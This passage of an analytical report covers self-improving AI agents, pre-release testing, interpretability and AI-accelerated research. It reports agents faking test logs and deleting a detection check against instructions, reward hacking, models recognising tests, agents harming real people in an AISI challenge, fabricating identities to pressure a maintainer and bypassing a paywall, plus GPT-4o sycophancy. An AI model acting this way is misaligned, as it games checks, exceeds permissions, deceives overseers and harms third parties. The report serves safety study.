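2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature, such as a tool for editing single lines.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children then attempt another 140.
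5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The scores therefore affect how likely an agent is to have offspring but don't affect whether it survives. This was useful because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents. A version of the system that kept only the latest working agent made less progress, since one bad change made all later changes harder.

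After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. A score based on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so luck can't explain a gain of 30 points. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also did well on Polyglot, scoring 28.9%, and its advantage over the starting agent grew when Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with a newer one.

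The system also found a way to defeat a test. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, describes how an agent sometimes wrote a fake log of tests it had never run. The log became part of the text the agent was working from, so the agent later treated the tests as passed. To get the system to fix this, Zhang and colleagues added code that printed special markers whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own writing, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding such imitations and using real tools.

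One agent reached 1.67 without tampering with the check. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had removed the code that printed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. It could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format, so the edit alone doesn't prove that the agent meant to cheat. Whatever the intent, a system that favours high scores will favour a change that breaks the check.

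Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent without that precaution. They caught this case because the archive records every edit and a person can read the code. If the change had been to a model's weights, there would have been no line of code to find.

### Hidden grades

AIDE², a research agent built by Srikanth and colleagues, rewrites itself and tests each new version before adopting it. The new version works on a set of machine learning and programming problems with a fixed budget and can measure its progress on public data. It replaces the current version only if its solutions score higher on private data, and it doesn't see that score. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers at the researchers' company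 had developed over two years scored 0.749.

One accepted change kept the agent's prompts at a roughly constant length, whereas the original had added its whole history to each prompt. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. One of these tested weather forecasting, a subject that none of the selection tasks covered.

Srikanth and colleagues also checked for a side effect. They had agents write fast GPU programs and counted how often the speed-up vanished once the program was part of a real training run. They treat such cases as reward hacking. The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 test cases) for the first agent to 32% (12 of 38) for the last. With so few cases, the true size of the drop is uncertain. But if it is real, selection on one measure improved a behaviour that nobody was selecting for, and the researchers learned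 of it only because they ran another test afterwards.

The final agent also contained a patch to the evaluation itself, which stopped one scoring script from crashing on all its test cases when a single one failed. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a repair, which seems fair. But a candidate that can repair its own evaluation can probably also damage it, as the missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine show.

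AIDE² is less recursive than its description suggests, because the fixed, human-engineered agent proposed all the rewrites in the main run. When Srikanth and colleagues gave that job to one of the improved agents for three runs of 50 steps, the final grade averaged 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-engineered agent did it. Three runs are too few to tell which is better. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, warns that producing better agents does not show that a system has become better at producing improvements.

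### Gains in one ability and losses in another

The systems described so far changed only the scaffold. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also lets an agent train its own model, and each new version takes over the next round of work. The agent started as Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, in a minimal scaffold, and had up to ten rounds of three hours each. In four of the runs, it received only a broad goal and no benchmark, so it had to invent its own tests.

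The table shows the scores, in percent, before and after those runs. The scores cover science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2026), practical computer tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and short factual questions (SimpleQA).

| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Improve in general | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
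| Improve reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Improve tool use | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Improve knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |

The knowledge run is the best example of successive improvement. The agent first changed its scaffold, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82% to 85%. The changed agent then wrote 48 training examples and fine-tuned its own model on them, which raised the score to 88%. Over the same run, its GPQA Diamond score fell by 12 points, although its instructions were to avoid making its existing abilities worse.

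Qu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra improve the same starting system. Across all twelve runs with broad goals, 25 of the 48 final scores were lower than at the start and 18 were higher. Some of these differences are noise, since AIME 2026 has only 30 problems and they did each run only once, but using stronger models clearly did not guarantee a better result.

Unlike the other two systems, RSI-Env leaves the agent to judge whether a new version is better. Its controller checks only that the version loads and runs, which helps to explain the losses. Qu and colleagues measured the benchmark scores separately. In another run, the agent could request its SimpleQA score while it worked, but it still finished at 65.6%, more than 16 points below the start. A test is evidently not enough if new versions don't have to pass it. A rule that rejected any version with a large loss on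 any of the four benchmarks would have blocked the final version from the knowledge run, but it would have protected only the abilities those benchmarks measure.

### What a machine can check

*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 recent self-improving systems and finds that 69% use a target that a machine can check, such as software tests, an answer key or a numerical score. This includes nearly all the systems that work on science, because their questions have known answers.

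In a second count, Tan and colleagues ranked 22 fields by how hard it is to check the work. Work is easiest to check by running a program or matching an answer, followed by simulation, reproducing a published result and carrying out a laboratory procedure. It is hardest to check when only an expert can judge it. Of 55 improvement loops, 53 were in the three easiest groups. The pattern remained when they controlled for how much models already know about each field, but that analysis covered only 17 fields, and Tan and colleagues assigned the ranks themselves. Models do quite well on exam questions in law, history and clinical medicine, but almost nobody has built a self-improving system for practising them.

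Behaviour is much more like law than programming in this respect, because no answer key shows whether a chatbot gave in too easily to a user who was partly right. Developers can have another model rate the conversation, which makes a loop of modification and testing possible, but the loop selects for whatever that model rates highly.

### Testing behaviour before release

AI companies increasingly use models to test how other models behave. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the exploratory conversations that human testers used to hold. A person describes a situation in a few sentences, such as a user who firmly believes something false about a medicine. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools over many turns, and can go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores the conversations for deception, sycophancy and other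 faults. Anthropic first demonstrated Petri on 14 models, using 111 such descriptions.

Petri can reveal how a model might fail, but not how often it will fail in normal use, because the situations are invented. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for estimating that rate. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Other models then search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. The resulting rate is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

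They applied this to several models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's older test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time. When the comparison also included misaligned actions, such as deceiving users about tools, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

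Its estimates of the actual rates were less impressive, generally within a factor of two to five of the truth. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 rates that changed substantially, but on only 3 of the 9 that did not. It is therefore most useful for the large changes, which a developer most needs to know about, but the developer can't tell beforehand which rates will change substantially.

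The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, without which the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. However, Williams and colleagues found that the method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, even though nobody had been looking for that behaviour.

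Simulating deployment partly answers the objection that tests cover only what someone thought to test, because users supply the situations. Someone, or some model, still has to recognise a bad reply. The sample also limits what the method can find. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service that handled 100 million conversations daily. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

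Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an untested model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated work for the real work 11.6% of the time when comparing the two. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original code, the original conversation and records of similar tool calls.

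### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognizes it as a test and therefore behaves differently. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to measure how easy tests are to recognize.

| Measure | Real conversations (%) | Older tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4 | 98.9 to 100 |
| The model mentions in its reasoning that its alignment is being tested | 0.018 | 1.2 to 26.8 |
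| The model reasons about how it is being overseen or graded | 0.12 | 62 to 76 |

The last two rows compare real conversations only with alignment tests. The first row also includes programming and mathematics tests, which models recognise mostly from their format. In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations.

A test can still measure a model's abilities when the model recognises it, but it is less informative about how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research priorities, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example of a model that often remarked that it was probably being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent this suspicion, misbehaviour became more common in some of the tests.

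Testing a model on real conversations removes most of the clues that it is being tested, but only covers situations that already occur in ordinary use. A developer also needs to know what a model would do if it could copy its own weights or disable a safety system. Few users' conversations contain such an opportunity, so testers have to construct one, which the model can more easily recognise as a test.

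### Reading the model's internal activity

If a model might hide its intentions from a test, it would help to read them directly. For now, testers often rely instead on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Williams and colleagues gave their graders this reasoning when looking for deception, but warn that it may reveal less in future.

This may already be happening. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), a statement of Anthropic's plans for studying what happens inside models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

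The alternative is to examine the model's activations. One tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the activity in a model's middle layers makes it more likely to produce. This can reveal a concept that the model is using but that does not appear in its output. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary text. For the friendly chatbot, such a tool might show that the model had recognised a user's claim as false just before agreeing with it. Testing only the replies could not distinguish this from a failure to recognise the false claim, and the two faults need different remedies.

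Lindsey says that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, although Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. Their readings can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the original Jacobian lens averaged over many positions in a text, some of which corrupted the result, and they built a better version mainly by discarding those positions. A translation into text can also be fluent but wrong, and there is usually no independent record of what a model was "thinking" to compare it with. These tools can still be valuable as a second check, because they may catch failures that behavioural tests miss.

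The team has also moved away from its long-standing goal of explaining neural networks completely, which has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These changes make it less likely that the short proofs discussed earlier will soon be available for large models. But Lindsey's listed aims include anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment, so the same tools may eventually improve forecasts too.

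### How selection wears out a test

A test becomes less trustworthy each time someone uses it to choose between versions, for two separate reasons.

First, a rewrite can score well by luck. Suppose an agent makes 99 rewrites that have no effect, and the test score varies randomly from one version to the next. The best of the 100 versions, including the original, will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. If the agent adopts a rewrite whenever it beats the best score so far, it will adopt about four of them on average (the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 is 4.19). AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run and two and four in two further runs. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore weak evidence of progress, and the case for AIDE² depends mostly on the four benchmarks that were not used for selection. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that one falsely accepted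 rewrite can misdirect all later ones, because they build on it.

Fresh test questions solve this problem, because a version that was merely lucky will lose its advantage on questions that nobody used to select it. Deployment simulation is a particularly good source of fresh questions because users start new conversations every day.

The second reason is that a test has blind spots, and selecting copies by their scores favors those that exploit them. The agent that removed the markers would have scored 2.0 on any number of new tasks, because the fault was in the method of checking. The remedy is a different kind of check, such as a person reading the code, another judge or a reading of the model's activations. A developer can keep one such check out of the selection process and use it only for a final decision. If the developer changes the model and tries again every time it fails that check,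 the check becomes part of the selection process and gradually becomes less reliable.

### When a test can replace a forecast

Developers mostly don't need to predict a modification's effects if they can test it on a copy, provided the trial is quick and contained and the test measures what they care about. Edits to a coding agent's scaffold nearly meet these conditions. AIDE² took about two hours per rewrite, and its failed rewrites did no harm. The system improved without a good forecaster, though one would have saved some of that time.

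A forecast is worth more when a trial costs more. AIDE² tried about 14 rewrites for each one it accepted. At $100 per trial, each accepted change would cost $1,400, and a forecaster that doubled the share of good proposals would save $700 of that. If each trial were a $10 million training run, the same forecaster would save $70 million per accepted change.

Developers usually test on a smaller model first to avoid such costs, but then they must predict whether the result will hold for the large one. Scaffold changes seem to carry over fairly well, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's results with other models suggest. Changes to training carry over less reliably, as Anthropic's experiment with weak models supervising stronger ones showed. A dataset can also affect one model but not another, so a change that is harmless in a small copy may still harm the large one.

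Testing is easier for the company with the friendly chatbot. Fine-tuning a copy on a thousand rows costs little, and the copy can answer a few thousand test questions before any customer uses it. If the company can measure the final rate of sycophancy, it doesn't need to forecast it. But it still has to anticipate what to measure, which is where a forecast based on the dataset or an open-ended audit could help most.

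A test is a poor substitute for a forecast when creating the copy is itself dangerous. A model with much greater hacking ability might escape the test environment, and someone could steal its weights before the tests were finished. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have already attacked real people and computer systems, and that one of Anthropic's investigations concerned an incident in AISI's cyber testing. Isolated computers and limited access reduce the danger. A developer can also pause training at intervals to test the model, so that the first dangerous version is only slightly more capable than one already tested. The safe interval between tests depends on how much the model might change before the next one, which the developer has to predict before resuming training.

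## What happens inside AI companies

How often a developer has to test depends on how fast its models are changing, and outsiders usually have to guess at that. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to measure the company's pace, which led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's assessment, METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

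Their main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

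METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. People who see only released models would probably have put the figure lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

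*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Suppose that half of past progress came from better methods and half from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much labour.

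Cotra's own estimate is 4 to 9 times at the start of the acceleration and perhaps 10 times now, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, but such reports are not very reliable. When staff put the gain from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about 4 times, Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was making all of their work four times as fast. But even a much smaller speed-up would give the people who judge the results far more to judge, unless AI also takes over part of the judging.

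The assessment gives much less evidence about whether Anthropic can foresee the effects of its changes, because AECI covers only well-specified tasks, not side effects such as sycophancy.

### The factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the company reaches it when progress is twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

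The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR also read, was less certain, with a central estimate just below 2 and a true figure that could plausibly be higher than 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

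METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company has already met it.

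Anthropic therefore had trouble telling, even with all its internal data, whether AI had doubled the company's rate of progress. Any such speedup would already have happened, and the company was actively trying to measure it. Predicting the side effects of a single training change is harder, because they haven't happened yet and the company may not be trying to measure them.

### Who checks the code

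Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of production lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It is somewhat conservative, because some of the remaining lines came from automatic code generators rather than people. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of that claim.

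These are the company's own unaudited figures, and Tom's Hardware points out that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. Other companies have reported much lower shares. Fortune (2026) reports about 30% for Microsoft, but that figure is from April 2025.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines and ignores their quality. But a person or a machine still has to review all those lines, and human code review has become a new bottleneck at the company.

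Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to the codebase before it merges. The company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. The result is useful because those bugs had got past the company's existing checks. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude flags code that is fine, which affects how much of its advice engineers have time to follow.

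The result also concerns bugs that human engineers had written. When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, the reviewer may share the author's blind spots and could catch a smaller share of the bugs. Even catching a third may not be enough to keep up with the growth in code. Suppose serious bugs are as common per line as before, which is roughly what one would expect if Claude's code is now about as good as human code, as many of Anthropic's staff believe. Eight times as many lines would then contain eight times as many serious bugs, and a reviewer that removed a third of them would leave a little over five times as many as before.

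Reviewing code is also the easier part of checking a modification, since even a flawless training script can produce a sycophantic model.

People still decide which results to trust. Anthropic says humans have an advantage in this for now, as well as in choosing problems and recognising dead ends. Its comparison of next steps in research, described earlier, supports this. On a second set of 127 occasions, when the researcher's own next step was good, the models' suggestion was better only about 20% of the time.

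But AI already does some of the judging. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude also judged whether each session had succeeded. The judge counted a session as a success if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction, so the count could have included sessions with mistakes that neither the user nor the judge noticed.

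In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers, and Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Nobody had predicted the crashes, but the damage was limited because crashes are easy to notice and this one was fixed quickly.

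Companies also need to monitor the agents that make the changes. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, resembled the friendly chatbot. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

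OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

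Two changes can each pass a test alone but fail together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while each of two new signals scores the honest reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.8. The table shows the total reward when each new signal gets a weight of 20% and the main signal gets the rest.

| Reward signals in use | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
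|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Main signal and first new signal | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Main signal and second new signal | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Main signal and both new signals | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Training favours the honest reply unless both new signals are present. A developer could discover this by testing the two signals together, as OpenAI did, but only if the test measures flattery.

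| Check before release | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No reason to block the release | They focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model | The measures could not reveal sycophancy in enough detail |
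| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions |

The user trial had a weakness because it relied on measures such as thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model on. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would have done well in both training and the trial. The expert testers were a more independent check, although sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for and some were more concerned about tone and style.

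OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear from early use, including user complaints. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company now explains that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Anyone who had to estimate the effect of the thumbs-up signal on sycophancy would have had good reason to expect an increase. The size of the increase would have been much harder to predict, since it depended on the other changes. However, OpenAI did not measure sycophancy before a release, so there was no measured result to predict.

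### Lessons nobody meant to teach

The thumbs-up signal rewarded flattery fairly directly. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines how ordinary training data can also produce odd behaviour by accident. Companies assemble post-training data from many datasets, each intended to teach one behaviour. The datasets also contain incidental patterns in wording or format, which the model can learn too.

For example, suppose one dataset trains a model to correct false claims, and nearly all of its questions have the same short format. The model may learn that questions in this format call for a correction. The researchers found models that reject true facts when a question presents them in a particular way. They looked for such failures in models from the Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 generations, and built a tool that traces failures to the data responsible. The tool needs access to the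 training data, which is public for Tülu 3, an open model they studied, but not for the commercial models.

As with the mixed datasets described earlier, reading individual rows would not reveal the problem. A forecaster would have to notice that a format appears in one dataset but not the others. A company's own staff are best placed to notice this because they can see the whole collection, but different teams may have assembled different parts of it.

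### Surprises in 2026

Several of the surprises reported in 2026 involved agents taking actions that nobody had asked for. On 28 July, security staff at AISI noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had set several models a cyber security challenge and run it 122 times, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

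Bot Mutiny, citing Anthropic's account, reports that in a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

This evaluation shows how easily a small test could miss such behaviour, though it doesn't show that the models would behave this way in ordinary use. The behaviour occurred in about 8% of runs. If every run had the same 8% chance, a tester who ran the challenge ten times would have had about a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The data transfers also alerted AISI, and a subtler action might not have caused any.

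In another case, during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude requested an access token and got round a paywall to collect vote counts from the US state of Georgia, though nobody had asked it to, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic says that Claude obtained only aggregate counts and did not reach individual voters' records. This kind of behaviour is hard to anticipate from a description of the task because the agent was pursuing a harmless goal.

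The software around a model can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, had a gap that lasted eleven months (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Discovering it led Anthropic to revise its assessment of some chemical and biological risks. Formal proof might help with safeguards like these, because whether every conversation passes through a filter is a precise question.

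### Slower releases and more checks

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and decided that behaviour problems could block a launch even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. These measures address the failure that had just occurred, but they did not keep calculator hacking, the odd use of a web browser described earlier, out of GPT-5.1 later that year. OpenAI concedes that its tests will not catch everything and that some problems first appear in real use.

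In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

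The 14-day wait gives people time to test a new model before it starts helping to design and check its successors. Whether two weeks is long enough depends on the fault. GPT-4o's sycophancy became obvious within three days, but only because hundreds of millions of people could use the model. A group of testers would see far fewer conversations in two weeks. Anthropic's classifier gap went unnoticed for eleven months. The wait would help most with common faults that testers know how to recognise.

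In the November primer mentioned at the start, AISI warns that faster AI research could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. If an advance that used to take six months takes three, testers have half as long to examine it and must work faster to be as thorough.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) had already said that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, partly because risks now appear during development and not just after release. AISI wants to work with companies on better practices that could later become formal standards, but is not trying to impose requirements. For now, the companies largely decide how much checking is enough.

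### What outsiders can't see

Evidence from AI companies makes prediction look worse than it is in one respect, because successful predictions rarely become public. If an engineer expects a proposed dataset to make the model sycophantic and leaves it out, there is no incident to report. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, but when it explained the failed one, it didn't discuss how well its staff had predicted the effects of the others. Three known surprises would be a terrible record over 10 changes but a very good one over 3,000, and outsiders don't know how many changes a company made or what anyone expected from them.

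Companies also choose much of what they disclose, which creates a bias in the other direction. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers, which is plausible for details of training methods. But the redactions also cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

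Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have helped compare how much goes into making changes with how much goes into understanding them. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

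Outside reviewers can still improve what companies publish. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had drawn strong conclusions from a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

A company could keep a dated record of what its staff and models predict each training change will do, then have an outside reviewer score the predictions. The reviewer could publish a Brier score and the number of predictions without revealing any training methods. The score would be most informative if the company recorded a prediction for every change, including those it expected to be harmless.

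## Expert forecasts and arguments about which ability matures first

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to expect automated AI research sooner. The most detailed forecasts cover three milestones and come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

- An *automated coder* exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
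- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather use only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the best human experts at virtually every task.

### When AI might take over AI research

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, began 2026 with a median of late 2029 for the automated coder and moved it to mid-2028 in the spring, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the AI Futures Project added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

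*months until the automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))*

Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of five months, a present uplift of 2 and a required uplift of 20. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date at roughly May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward by about six months.

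In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted METR's findings to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The table shows predictions from several of their methods.

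| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much research speed each extra point of benchmark score adds | July or December 2027 |
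| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from one company and the first method is a simplified version of the last.

Other forecasters reacted less strongly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, partly because Anthropic reported that Claude led more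 than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

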